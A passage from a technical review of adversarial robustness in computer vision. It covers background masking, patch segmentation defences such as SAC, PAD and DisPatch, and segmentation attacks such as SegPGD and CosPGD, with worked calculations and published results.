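Another useful control is a mask that ignores the object. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme*, divided each image into a grid and blacked out every cell with a fixed probability, during both training and testing. The system classified 20 randomly masked copies of an image and returned the most common label. When that probability was 3/4, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one PGD attack was 84.78%, compared with 40.29% for an unprotected classifier. But Xu and colleagues computed the attacks with the masking switched off, and deleting pixels at random looks impressive against an attacker who hasn't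 prepared for it. A foreground mask should therefore beat a random mask of the same area, under an attack that takes the masking into account, before researchers attribute its robustness to separating the object from the background.

### The pixel-counting argument

Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that masking helps because it leaves the attacker fewer inputs to change. They rely on *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018), which showed how vulnerability grows with the number of input values.

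For a small perturbation, the gradient determines how much the loss rises. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker does best by moving every value by ε in the harmful direction, which gives

rise in loss ≈ ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

The simplest case is a single neuron that multiplies each of d inputs by a weight and adds the results. Developers usually start training with weights of about 1/√d, which keeps the output on the same scale for any number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, each weight is about 0.01. Random noise of size ε in each input mostly cancels, shifting the output by about √10,000 × 0.01ε = ε. An attacker matches the sign of each change to that of its weight, so nothing cancels and the output shifts by 10,000 × 0.01ε = 100ε. In general, the attacker's shift is d · ε/√d = ε√d, so the perturbation needed for a given shift is proportional to 1/√d.

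Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same scaling holds at the start of training for many standard deep networks. To test whether it also holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. With ordinary training, vulnerability again grew with √d.

Suppose that masking amounts to reducing d, and that a share k of the pixels remains. The attacker then needs a perturbation 1/√k times as large:

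- COCO crops: 1/√0.56 ≈ 1.34
- traffic signs: 1/√0.25 = 2

A perturbation budget of 8 against the masked classifier would do about as much harm as a budget of 6 against the unmasked COCO classifier, or a budget of 4 against the unmasked sign classifier.

These factors describe how much larger a perturbation must be to fool the classifier, and they don't translate directly into accuracy under attack. That accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. If a perturbation of 1 fools an ordinary classifier on nearly every image, raising that threshold to 1.34 or 2 makes no difference at a budget of 8. If adversarial training has already raised the threshold to 7 on many images, a factor of 1.34 raises it to 9.4, and the classifier now gets those images right under attack. The gain in accuracy therefore depends on how many images have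 thresholds just below the budget. This could explain why, on COCO, masking helped much more after adversarial training.

However, these factors may not hold for masking. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues changed the size of the network's input, whereas masking leaves it the same. The neuron in the example would still have 10,000 inputs, of which 7,500 are now black. If its weights stay at 0.01, an attacker with the remaining 2,500 pixels can shift the output by 25ε. In a neuron built for 2,500 inputs, the weights would be 0.02 and the shift would be 50ε. With the weights unchanged, then, keeping a quarter of the pixels makes the necessary perturbation four times as large instead of twice as large, and the factor for COCO becomes 1.79. But no single factor accounts for all the effects of masking, because it also removes any evidence that the background supplied for the right answer, and retraining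 may increase the weights on the object.

Adversarial training is another difficulty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the dependence on d weakened and eventually disappeared as adversarial training became stronger, yet it was with adversarial training that masking helped on COCO. With adversarial training, masking also helped less on the traffic signs than on the COCO crops, although the traffic-sign masks removed far more of the image.

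Extra pixels that carry information about the object can help the classifier more than they help the attacker. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the experiment with real ImageNet photographs, adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at 256 by 256 pixels than on shrunken copies.

Recent work does support the general link between input size and vulnerability. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images to a range of sizes and attacked several kinds of network, including some hardened against attack. Attacks succeeded with less distortion at higher resolutions. Forcing one particular wrong label took only a little more distortion than causing any error, and the difference narrowed as the images grew. They leave open whether the cause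 is the geometry of large inputs combined with the data, or the design of the networks. Like the 2018 experiments, theirs varied the resolution of whole images, so they don't measure the effect of blanking part of an image.

### Full image, box and mask

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, compared different amounts of background directly. He began with ObjectNet and drew boxes around the target objects in 18,574 images. He then took 1,130 of these images and attacked three ImageNet classifiers with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. These are the accuracies under attack, with ε on the scale from 0 to 255:

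| Classifier | Full image, ε = 2 | Box, ε = 2 | Full image, ε = 8 | Box, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.53% | 3.27% | 0.09% | 1.06% |
| Inception v3 | 3.18% | 9.03% | 1.42% | 4.87% |
| ResNet-152 | 2.39% | 10.62% | 1.15% | 6.64% |

Boxes helped in every case, but they don't amount to a defence. Even the best classifier got only one image in 15 right at a perturbation budget of 8 under FGSM, which is a much weaker attack than PGD.

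The number of pixels can't explain the improvement under attack, because Borji resized both the full images and the boxes to 224 by 224 pixels. He suggests that full images give the attacker more opportunity because more of their pixels matter little to the correct decision. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers got more images right before the attack when they saw only the boxes. Without an attack, boxes raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 20 to 30 points, and in one comparison accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. ImageNet classifiers also train mostly on close views of single objects, and a boxed object looks more like those images than a cluttered room does.

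To remove that mismatch, Borji trained a separate classifier for each kind of input. He used 1,000 COCO images, 700 for training and 300 for testing, from the same ten classes as Vaishnavi and colleagues. One ResNet-18 received full images, another boxes, and a third objects cut out on a dark background. Without an attack, the three classifiers scored 66.9%, 78.0% and 80.3%, respectively.

His measurements of area also show how much background a box leaves. On average, the box covers 32.7% of the image, and the object covers 58.1% of the box. Multiplying these averages gives approximate shares:

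object = 0.327 × 0.581 = 19.0% of the image

background inside the box = 0.327 × 0.419 = 13.7% of the image

share of all background kept = 13.7 / (100 − 19.0) = 16.9%

The box discards about 83% of the background. But the classifier receives an enlarged crop, and 41.9% of that crop is still background. At 224 by 224 pixels, about 21,000 of the crop's 50,176 pixels are background that the attacker can perturb.

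Borji attacked the three classifiers with FGSM and with five steps of PGD. The one trained on cut-out objects was the most robust to both, and its lead grew with the perturbation budget. The attacker could still perturb the black area around the object in this test, and robustness rose further when Borji removed those perturbations. These results partly separate two effects that the experiment by Vaishnavi and colleagues left combined. Training and testing on cut-out objects helped, and keeping the attacker from changing background pixels helped further.

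Borji reports these results as curves, without exact figures. With 300 test images, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to about six percentage points. None of the classifiers had adversarial training, and five steps of PGD is a weak attack. The masks came from COCO's annotations, and Borji, too, calls his results an upper bound.

The classifier trained on cut-out objects was also the most robust to ordinary noise and blur, and to rotated, shifted and rescaled objects. Nobody had optimised those changes to fool it, so some of its advantage is unrelated to adversarial attacks.

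### Keeping pixels by relevance

A pipeline can also do without a segmenter and obtain the mask from the classifier itself. For this, Brama and Grinshpoun (2020), in *Heat and Blur*, use layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a classifier's output back through the network and gives each pixel a score for its contribution. Their defence has four steps:

1. The classifier processes the suspicious image and produces a label.
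2. Relevance propagation turns that output into a heatmap, and the code keeps roughly the top 5% of pixels.
3. A Gaussian blur smooths the whole image.
4. The code puts the original values of the selected pixels back into the blurred image, and the classifier processes the result.

Brama and Grinshpoun observed that the pixels with the highest scores tend to lie on the outlines of the main object, even when an attack has changed the label. In one example, the classifier labels a perturbed photograph of a Rhodesian ridgeback dog as "Egyptian cat". After the procedure, the sharp outlines stand out against the blur, and the classifier returns the right breed. The background keeps its colours and rough texture because these also help recognition.

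The method was tested on VGG-19 with ImageNet photographs, mostly using 500 to 800 pairs of original and attacked images for each type of attack. VGG-19 gave the cleaned images labels close in meaning to the correct ones, even where exact accuracy remained limited. The method moderately reduced accuracy on unattacked images.

Brama and Grinshpoun also tested an attacker who knows about the defense and changes only the top 5% of pixels, which are not blurred. These attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, but they could have been stronger. Each round computed a perturbation for the whole image against the undefended classifier, then kept only the part on the selected pixels. The attack made no use of the other 95% of pixels, which still reach the classifier in blurred form.

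Blurring doesn't neutralise those pixels. A Gaussian blur with a width of one pixel, typical of the settings in Heat and Blur, shrinks independent noise to about 28% of its original size, but a perturbation that varies slowly across the image passes through almost unchanged. An attacker can find such a perturbation by including the blur in the optimisation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes an attack on a simpler defence, which blurred every image with a 3-by-3 average before classification. The attack treated the blur and the classifier as one network and needed no more distortion than it did without the blur. Heat and Blur also uses a heatmap that changes with the image, which complicates the optimisation, but the published test doesn't show that this prevents a successful attack.

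### What happens when the mask fails

Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, raise a more basic objection to both Heat and Blur and the masks of Vaishnavi and colleagues. Both defences depend on the system reliably separating the object from the background at prediction time, from an image the attacker has tampered with. A perturbation confined to the background can make a detector miss the object, and an informed attacker can optimise a single perturbation against the mask and the classifier together.

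A rough calculation shows how reliable the mask has to be. Let s be the share of images on which the attacker ruins the mask, and assume that a ruined mask always leads to a wrong label and is equally likely on every image. If accuracy under attack is A with correct masks and U without masks, then the pipeline scores (1 − s) · A, and masking is worthwhile only while

s < 1 − U/A

The limit is 1 − 30.80/53.62, or about 43%, for the adversarially trained COCO classifiers, and 1 − 55.25/64.57, or about 14%, for the traffic signs. An attacker who can ruin one mask in six would therefore make the traffic sign pipeline perform worse than it would without masks. The true limits are somewhat higher if the classifier still gets some images right with bad masks, and lower if the attacker can ruin masks mainly on images that the classifier would otherwise have gotten right.

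### Using masks only in adversarial training

Tong and colleagues propose using masks only during training, to mark where the attack algorithm may make large changes. The trained classifier takes in whole images and needs no localiser, so an attacker has no mask to target.

Their threat model differs from the usual one as well. Ordinary adversarial training assumes changes too small to notice anywhere, but an attacker may only need to avoid suspicion. People pay less attention to the sand behind a cow than to the cow, so the attacker can get away with larger changes there, as long as they don't catch the eye. Tong and colleagues call this a dual-perturbation attack. With F as the foreground mask and B as the background mask, the attacker solves

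max over δ of L(h(x+δ), y) + λ · S(x+δ)

subject to ‖δ⊙F‖ ≤ ε_F and ‖δ⊙B‖ ≤ ε_B

The first term is the loss of the classifier h. S is the foreground score, the share of a viewer's attention that DeepGaze II, the fixation model described earlier, predicts will fall on the foreground. Noise that draws attention to the background lowers S. The weight λ sets how much loss the attacker gives up to keep the background inconspicuous.

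To find the perturbation, they modify PGD:

1. **Start.** The algorithm picks a random perturbation within the smaller budget on the foreground and within the larger one on the background.
2. **Split.** It computes the gradient for the complete image, then takes one step on the foreground and a separate step on the background. It projects each part back into its own budget.
3. **Merge.** It adds the two parts together and repeats the process from the combined image.

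In a version with ℓ∞ budgets of 4 for the cow and 20 for the sand, the projection cuts a change of 6 to a cow pixel down to 4 but leaves the same change to a sand pixel alone. Because the two regions don't overlap, projecting them separately satisfies both limits exactly. The merged image matters for the gradient because the best change to the cow depends on what the attack has already done to the sand.

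Adversarial training then works as usual, with this attack in place of ordinary PGD. Tong and colleagues ran their main experiments on ten ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34. They measured perturbations with the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and set budgets of 2 for the foreground and 20 for the background. If the foreground and background each fill half of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, these budgets allow an even change per colour value of about 2 in the foreground and 19 in the background, on a scale from 0 to 255.

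Against a dual-perturbation attack with these budgets, a classifier with ordinary adversarial training scored below 10%. The classifier trained on dual perturbations did up to 40 points better. It also did better against ordinary PGD with large budgets, by about 20 points for budgets above 3, and lost relatively little accuracy on clean images. Moderate values of λ made the background less conspicuous without weakening the attack much.

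The ImageNet-10 test set has only 100 images, ten per class, so at an accuracy of 50% the margin of error is about ten points either way. A difference of 40 points is far too large to be due to chance, but a difference of five would mean little. The comparison also favours the new method, because Tong and colleagues trained it on the same budgets they used in the test. The other classifier had trained on a budget of 2 for the whole image but was tested with ten times as much in the background. The result shows that small-budget training doesn't carry over to large background changes, but not how the new classifier would fare against an attacker who chooses different regions.

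The choice of foreground is another weakness. The ImageNet-10 masks mark the pixels to which DeepGaze II assigns the most attention, which may include a cow's head but not its legs. The legs then count as background and get the larger perturbation budget, which makes training harder than intended, though probably not harmfully. A modern segmenter would produce better training masks, and no attacker could reach it if it were run offline.

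Tong and colleagues also attacked randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote. This defence is designed for small, even changes, and it again gave little protection against a heavily altered background. On another dataset, with six COCO classes and 1,200 test images, accuracy with a moderate amount of noise was 61.7% without an attack, 13.7% with ℓ∞ budgets of 4 and 20, and 1.9% with budgets of 8 and 40.

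Rothberg and colleagues had already tried a simpler version of this training, in which the attack perturbed only the area outside the middle of each image. On CIFAR-10, this training cut the classifier's loss under a background attack from 2.96 to 0.23 and slightly reduced its loss on clean images. But when the attack could change the entire image, the loss was 45.37, compared with 54.00 for ordinary training and 2.34 for standard adversarial training. Training against background changes alone left the object almost unprotected, which is a good reason to give the foreground its own perturbation budget, as Tong and colleagues do.

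The choice between masking at prediction time and training on dual perturbations depends on which failure the builder most needs to avoid. A mask can remove background changes of any size, as long as the localiser withstands the attack. Dual-perturbation training doesn't need a localiser, but it protects only against perturbations roughly within the budgets used in training. With either method, the classifier also needs adversarial training against perturbations to the object itself. With ordinary training, even perfect masks left the COCO classifier at 3% accuracy.

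### Tests with modern segmenters

All the experiments with foreground masks described above date from 2019 to 2021, before SAM was released. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of whether removing the background with a modern segmenter defends a classifier against adversarial perturbations.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) reports that masking helped a classifier on ImageNet photographs with swapped backgrounds. In one example, the classifier labelled a jay on a beach as a sea lion without masking, but labelled it correctly with masking. These backgrounds misled the classifier by accident, so the result isn't evidence about whether masking resists attacks.

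*Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (2025) tests attacks on a pipeline that combines SAM with a vision-language model to find malicious content in images. On 100 images, a PGD attack on SAM reduced the pipeline's segmentation success rate by 48.97%. Perturbations computed against the vision-language model didn't cause similar damage, apparently because the pipeline masks and resizes the image before that model receives it. The attacker hadn't optimised those perturbations through the masking and resizing, so this doesn't establish that the model is safe. The loss from attacking SAM is larger than the 43% at which masks would stop helping the COCO classifier. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different images and measures of failure, but a builder still has good reason to test attacks on the segmenter before relying on its masks.

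## Finding and removing adversarial patches by segmentation

A segmentation model can mark an adversarial patch so that code can blank it and pass the rest of the photograph, including the background, to the next model. This can help when the patch is on the object itself, where a mask of the object offers no protection.

Most research on this approach aims to protect object detectors. A detector uses context from a wide area, so a patch can make it miss objects elsewhere in the photograph. Blanking the patch can restore those detections, but it doesn't reveal whatever the patch covers.

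### Segment and Complete

The best-known defence of this kind comes from Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*. SAC, as they call it, leaves the detector unchanged. It works in five steps:

1. **Train a patch segmenter.** Liu and colleagues attacked a detector to produce about 55,000 images, each with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels. They trained a small segmentation network on these images to mark the patch. In 30% of cases they substituted the clean original, so that the network also learned to return an empty mask.
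2. **Attack the segmenter and train it again.** PGD now changes the pixels inside the patch to make the segmenter's mask as wrong as possible, and the segmenter trains on the results. The training code placed the patch, so it knows the true mask and nobody has to label anything.
3. **Complete the shape.** An algorithm fills in the parts of the patch that the segmenter missed.
4. **Blank the region.** The code paints it black.
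5. **Run the detector** on the edited image.

Step 2 is what Liu and colleagues call self-adversarial training. With S as the segmenter, P as the patch and M as its true mask, it minimises

0.3 · E[L(S(x), 0)] + 0.7 · E[max over P of L(S(x with P), M)]

The first term penalises marks on clean images, and the second penalises errors under attack. Neither term includes the detector, so the same segmenter can protect different detectors.

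### Completing the mask

An attacker can also optimise a patch against the patch segmenter, since it is itself a segmentation model. The segmenter's mask may then have large holes, and the patch pixels left in the image may be enough to fool the detector. Shape completion assumes that the patch is a square of one of a few sizes (25, 50, 75, 100 or 125 pixels wide in the COCO tests).

The algorithm tries every position and size. Suppose that the segmenter has marked n pixels in total and that k of them lie inside a candidate square of width s. The number of pixels on which the mask and the square disagree, as a share of the square's area, is

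D = (s² + n − 2k) / s²

The completed mask is the union of all squares whose distance D from the segmenter's mask is at most a threshold γ, since any of them might be the patch. If the true patch is a square of a listed size and the segmenter's mask is within γ of it, the completed mask is guaranteed to cover the whole patch. This isn't a certificate against patch attacks, because nothing proves that the segmenter's mask will stay within γ of the patch.

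If an attack hides 30% of a 100 × 100-pixel patch and adds 500 false pixels elsewhere, then n is 7,500, k is 7,000, and D is 3,500/10,000 = 0.35. This is below a γ of 0.4, so the algorithm recovers the whole patch. An attacker who only makes holes in the mask must hide more than 40% of the patch to prevent this.

Choosing γ is difficult because no square matches at a low value, while a high value blanks much of the image. SAC therefore starts at 0.1 and raises γ towards 1 in up to 15 steps, stopping as soon as any square qualifies. Stopping at the first match weakens the guarantee. If the segmenter marks only a 75-by-75 corner of the 100-pixel patch, the 75-pixel square matches perfectly, so the search stops at 0.1 and leaves about 3,900 of the patch's 10,000 pixels in place. A fixed γ of 0.5 would have covered the whole patch, because the true patch has a D of 0.44.

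The same formula shows what happens when the other assumptions fail. Two separate 100-by-100-pixel patches, both marked perfectly, give n = 20,000 and a best D of exactly 1. Since γ never reaches 1, the algorithm detects no patch. With a perfectly marked strip of 200 by 50 pixels, the algorithm instead removes too much. The search eventually accepts 125-by-125-pixel squares in many positions, and their union blanks about four times the area of the strip.

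When the shape is unknown, Liu and colleagues combine the completed mask with the segmenter's own. The combined mask keeps whatever the segmenter found, including both patches, but combining doesn't shrink an oversized mask. The method worked well in their tests with circles, rectangles and ellipses, although the guarantee doesn't cover those shapes. A builder who expects several patches could run the completion separately on each connected region, but an attack that breaks one patch's mask into pieces would then cause problems.

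A defense cannot safely assume a patch's size any more than its shape. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that enlarges its patch whenever progress stalls, so the final size varies from image to image.

### Precision under attack

Liu and colleagues tested SAC with the detector Faster R-CNN on 1,000 images each from COCO and xView, a collection of overhead images. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is average precision averaged over the object classes, and counted a box as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The ordinary attack targets only the detector, and the adaptive attack targets the whole pipeline.

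| Images | No defence | SAC, ordinary attack | SAC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 75-pixel patch | 19.8% | 45.7% | 43.6% |
| COCO, 100-pixel patch | 14.4% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| COCO, 125-pixel patch | 9.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| xView, 50-pixel patch | 8.4% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| xView, 100-pixel patch | 5.3% | 23.2% | 22.1% |

On images without a patch, precision was 49.0% on COCO and 27.2% on xView, with or without SAC. An older defence, which smooths regions with steep gradients, reached 35.2% on COCO against the ordinary attack with 100-pixel patches, but only 15.9% against an adaptive attack.

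Most of SAC's resistance on COCO comes from self-adversarial training. Under the adaptive attack with 100-pixel patches, SAC scored 18.7% with the segmenter alone. Self-adversarial training raised that to 40.5%, and shape completion added 3.5 points. On xView, self-adversarial training raised the score from 11.1% to 15.4%, and shape completion added 6.7 points.

The adaptive attack had to get past SAC's thresholds, which have no useful gradient. Liu and colleagues therefore computed gradients as if each threshold passed its input through unchanged. They also tried two more elaborate versions, which were weaker. Even so, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found that adaptive attacks bypassed SAC easily. They used different patches, designed to work on many photographs of people. The figures in the last column are therefore better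 read as upper limits.

### Printed patches

A printed patch looks different depending on distance, angle and light. APRICOT is a set of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches designed to make detectors report objects that aren't there. It came with only boxes around the patches, so Liu and colleagues had three annotators outline each patch pixel by pixel and released the result as APRICOT-Mask.

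They trained a segmenter on photographs of 54 of the patches and tested it on 138 photographs of the other six. The number of photographs in which the detector reported the attacker's chosen object fell from 11 (7.97%) to three (2.17%). The drop is encouraging, but the sample is small and the attack was already weak, partly because its makers had used different detectors.

Counting only the attacker's chosen object also makes the defence look more effective than it is. *DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) used the other 873 photographs and matched each patch to the detector it was made for. With SAC, the success rate for the chosen object fell from 8.2% to 3.0%, but the rate at which the detector reported any object at the patch fell only from 42.4% to 41.1%. For one detector, SSD, the second rate rose from 31.5% to 43.7%.

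The black fill may be partly responsible. Liu and colleagues report that their detector sometimes labelled a blanked square as a television, a traffic light or a suitcase. They suggest fine-tuning the detector on images with randomly placed black blocks, but this loses some of the convenience of leaving the detector unchanged.

### Natural-looking patches and PAD

SAC's segmenter learned from patches that look like coloured noise. An attacker can use a generative model to make a patch that resembles a dog or a cartoon, which the segmenter may not detect. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, counted a patch as found if the mask covered at least half of it. SAC found all the noise patches, but for five of six natural-looking designs it found at most 1.3% of the patches.

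PAD, a defence that needs no training on patches, looks for two signs that a region came from elsewhere. A patch usually bears little relation to its surroundings, so PAD slides a window across the image and calculates how much information the pixels in each window carry about those in neighbouring windows. A patch may also have a different compression history, so PAD resaves the image as a JPEG at several quality levels and records how much each region changes.

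PAD averages the two resulting heatmaps, keeps the highest-scoring fifth of the pixels and removes isolated specks. This leaves a suspicious region that gives the patch's rough location but lacks clean edges. SAM then segments everything in the image, which requires finding outlines but not recognising patches. PAD blacks out each SAM mask with more than half its area in the suspicious region.

With Faster R-CNN, mAP averaged over the six natural-looking patch designs was 65.2% without a defence, 66.4% with SAC and 83.5% with PAD. On photographs without patches, PAD changed precision by less than half a point for the three detectors reported. On APRICOT's small development set, PAD did about as well as SAC, with an attack success rate of 2.27%, although SAC had been trained on APRICOT patches.

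The compression clue may be weaker for a printed patch, because patch and scene pass through the same camera. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD performed worse in physical tests than in digital ones and tended to mistake people for patches. Like a patch, a person in front of a plain wall has little in common with the surroundings. In their tests, PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. SAC was the fastest of the methods compared.

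Jing and colleagues' main experiments use patches that were not designed to defeat PAD. Zheng and colleagues tested an adaptive attack and found that PAD still worked well. They attribute this to SAM's complexity and PAD's reliance on meaning, which make the attack hard to optimise with gradients. For a builder, that explanation is more worrying than reassuring, because a defence that resists attack only because its gradients are hard to use may fail against an attack that approximates the gradients or doesn't use them.

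Training on more kinds of patches is an alternative to PAD. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a large collection of patches, precision against AdvCloak, a type of patch the collection did not include, rose from 4.2% to 71.3%.

### Replacing the patch with a plausible scene

DisPatch, by Ma and colleagues, redraws patches instead of using black squares. It divides the image into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw half the cells from the other half, then the reverse. Together, the two passes redraw the whole image. Ordinary regions change little, while a patch tends to change a lot. The code sorts the pixels into two groups by how much they changed and copies only the redrawn pixels from the more heavily changed group into the original image.

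This procedure always marks something, even when there is no patch. The cost is low because a wrongly marked piece of wall turns into another piece of wall. On a standard set of photographs of people, with three detectors and three kinds of patch, the averages were:

| Defence | mAP, no patch | mAP, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 68.6% |
| SAC | 92.4% | 70.1% |
| PAD | 93.9% | 87.2% |
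| DisPatch | 95.1% | 89.3% |

DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card. Its diffusion model and the detectors were all trained on COCO, which may explain why DisPatch even improved precision on clean photographs. That benefit might not extend to images of unusual subjects.

The adaptive test is the weak point in the evaluation of DisPatch. Ma and colleagues kept the original attack and added one term, which favours patches that the redrawing leaves unchanged. Precision with DisPatch stayed at or above 84%. But the added term conflicted with the attack's original goal and made the patches much less harmful even to an undefended detector, whose precision under one attack rose from 49.8% to at least 76.1%. An attack that optimised the detector's output after the replacement step would be more direct. The test also covered only one detector.

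In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, which doesn't include DisPatch, NutNet protected the 11 detectors best on average. It flags blocks of the image that a small network can't reconstruct well. NutNet's masks were only average at matching the true patch, while NAPGuard, which had the most accurate masks, protected the detectors slightly less well. A builder should therefore judge a patch remover by the detector's precision after removal, not by the IoU of the remover's masks.

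### When false alarms cost more than attacks

Most cameras rarely meet an adversarial patch, so a small loss on clean images can outweigh a large gain on attacked ones. Suppose a defence wrongly blanks something in 4% of clean images and costs 50 points of precision on those. It finds the patch in 80% of attacked images and restores precision to 80% there. All these rates are **invented**, and they give:

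| Images (invented numbers) | No defence | With defence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 88% | −2 points |
| Attacked | 30% | 70% | +40 points |

Let L be the loss on clean images, G the gain on attacked ones and f the share of images under attack. The defence breaks even when (1 − f) · L = f · G, which gives

f = L / (L + G) = 2 / 42 ≈ 4.8%

If fewer than about one image in 21 contains a patch, the defence lowers average precision. This is an estimate, because the mAP of a mixed set isn't exactly the weighted average of the mAPs of its parts. If an adaptive attack cuts the defence's gain on patched images to five points, the break-even share of patched images rises to 2/7, or 29%.

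Published tests of SAC differ widely on how common patches must be for the defence to help overall. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, SAC lost 1.5 points on clean images and gained 1.5 under attack, so it would help overall only if more than half of all images contained a patch. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, SAC gained 30 points under attack. With the same clean loss of 1.5 points, it would help overall if more than about 5% of images contained a patch. On Liu and colleagues' own COCO test, SAC lost nothing on clean images, so it would help however rare patches were. The builder has to measure the clean loss and the gain under attack on the camera's own photographs, with the kinds of patches that an attacker there could use.

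Average precision also weights every image equally. If an error on an attacked image does w times as much harm as one on a clean image, the break-even becomes L / (L + w · G). With the invented numbers and w = 20, it falls to 0.25%, or one image in 400. At that rate, the defence could be justified for a security camera that someone has a reason to evade, but probably not for a camera used to count cattle.

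## Attacks on detectors and fixed-class segmentation models

An attacker can target the detector or segmenter that determines which pixels the classifier receives, without attacking the classifier itself. Researchers had successfully attacked detectors and fixed-class segmenters years before SAM appeared.

### What an attacker wants from the mask

In the photograph of the cow on the beach, an attacker might try to erase the cow by making the segmenter label its pixels as sand and return an empty mask. The attacker could also move the mask onto a parasol or, if the pipeline keeps only "cow" pixels, get the cow relabelled as a horse. An attacker who has placed a sticker on the sand needs the mask to spread far enough to include it, so that the sticker reaches the classifier.

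These attacks don't need to mislabel many pixels. If the cow covers 10% of the photograph, an attack that erases it completely leaves 90% of the pixels correctly labelled. Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right label, can therefore be high even when the pipeline has lost the only object it needed.

The early attacks were already selective in this way. In 2017, Fischer and colleagues made a segmenter mislabel almost all the pixels of a chosen class, such as pedestrians, while its output elsewhere stayed nearly the same. Metzen and colleagues achieved something similar that year with a universal perturbation. They created their target output by deleting the pedestrians from the segmenter's own output and filling the gaps with the labels of the nearest remaining pixels.

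Many later attacks were designed to cause maximum damage and produced masks so chaotic that a simple check could catch them. In 2021, Chen, Wang and Crandall returned to selective changes with what they called semantically stealthy attacks, which alter the chosen labels and preserve the others. A street scene's mask can still look plausible after such an attack removes the pedestrians, so a pipeline can't rely on checking for strange masks.

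### Attacking many labels at once

An attack on an image classifier has to change only one label. A segmenter labels every pixel, so a 500 by 400 photograph gets 200,000 labels, and a single perturbation has to change every label the attacker targets. Each label depends on a wide area of the image, so an adjustment that changes one pixel's label from cow to sand may change another's back to cow.

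Plain PGD handles this badly because it maximizes the sum of the cross-entropy losses of all the pixels. The loss for one pixel is −log p, where p is the probability that the segmenter gives to the correct label. This loss has no upper limit, so PGD can keep raising the total by lowering p for pixels that are already misclassified, which gains the attacker nothing.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, proposed weighting the two kinds of pixel differently. With N pixels in the image, their loss is

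L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ(correct pixels) Lⱼ + λ/N · Σ(wrong pixels) Lₖ

λ(t) = (t − 1) / 2T

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. At the first step λ is 0 and only the correct pixels count. By the last step it is almost 1/2, and the attack treats all pixels nearly alike.

A small example shows the effect. Take four pixels and two classes, cow and sand. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct label's score has size 1 − p, which serves as a rough measure of how hard each pixel pulls on the attack. (It ignores differences in how strongly the image affects each score.) For an attack of 100 steps, the pulls are:

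| Pixel | p | Label now | PGD | SegPGD, step 1 | SegPGD, step 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Correct | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.60 | Correct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | Wrong | 0.70 | 0 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.01 | Wrong | 0.99 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Share of pull from A and B | | | 23% | 100% | 47% |

Under PGD, pixel D has about ten times as much influence on the update as pixel A, although D is already misclassified and pushing it further doesn't help the attack. SegPGD uses only A and B in its first step.

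Gu and colleagues found that gradually bringing back the pixels the model already misclassifies worked better than leaving them out (λ = 0) or giving them a fixed small weight. Pixels that the attack ignores can return to their correct labels. Dense Adversary Generation, which Xie and colleagues published in 2017 as an attack on both segmenters and detectors, roughly keeps λ at 0 throughout, since each step considers only the targets that the model still gets right.

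SegPGD still switches a pixel's weight abruptly when its label flips, which can make the attack oscillate. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaces the switch with a smooth weight. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the segmenter's probabilities for that pixel and the correct answer. In the example, pixels A to D would get weights of 0.99, 0.83, 0.39 and 0.01, so the weight falls gradually as the prediction gets worse.

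They tested the three attacks on DeepLabV3, a widely used convolutional segmenter, with photographs from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes and a background class. The perturbation budget was about 8 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. After 100 steps, the mIoU was 6.79% under PGD, 2.69% under SegPGD and almost zero under CosPGD. In one of their examples, PGD and SegPGD made the model label most of the image as a class that was actually present, so the region that belonged to that class was still labelled correctly. CosPGD changed the labels in that region too.

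The ranking of SegPGD and CosPGD did not hold in another study. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) ran both attacks for 300 steps on six segmenters with three budgets each. SegPGD left a lower pixel accuracy than CosPGD in all 18 cases and never left a higher mIoU. The two studies used different models and numbers of steps, and neither explains the disagreement. Anyone testing a segmenter should run both attacks and keep the worse result.

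### An ensemble of attacks

Croce and colleagues go further and combine three attacks of their own in an ensemble called SEA. The attacks differ in their losses:

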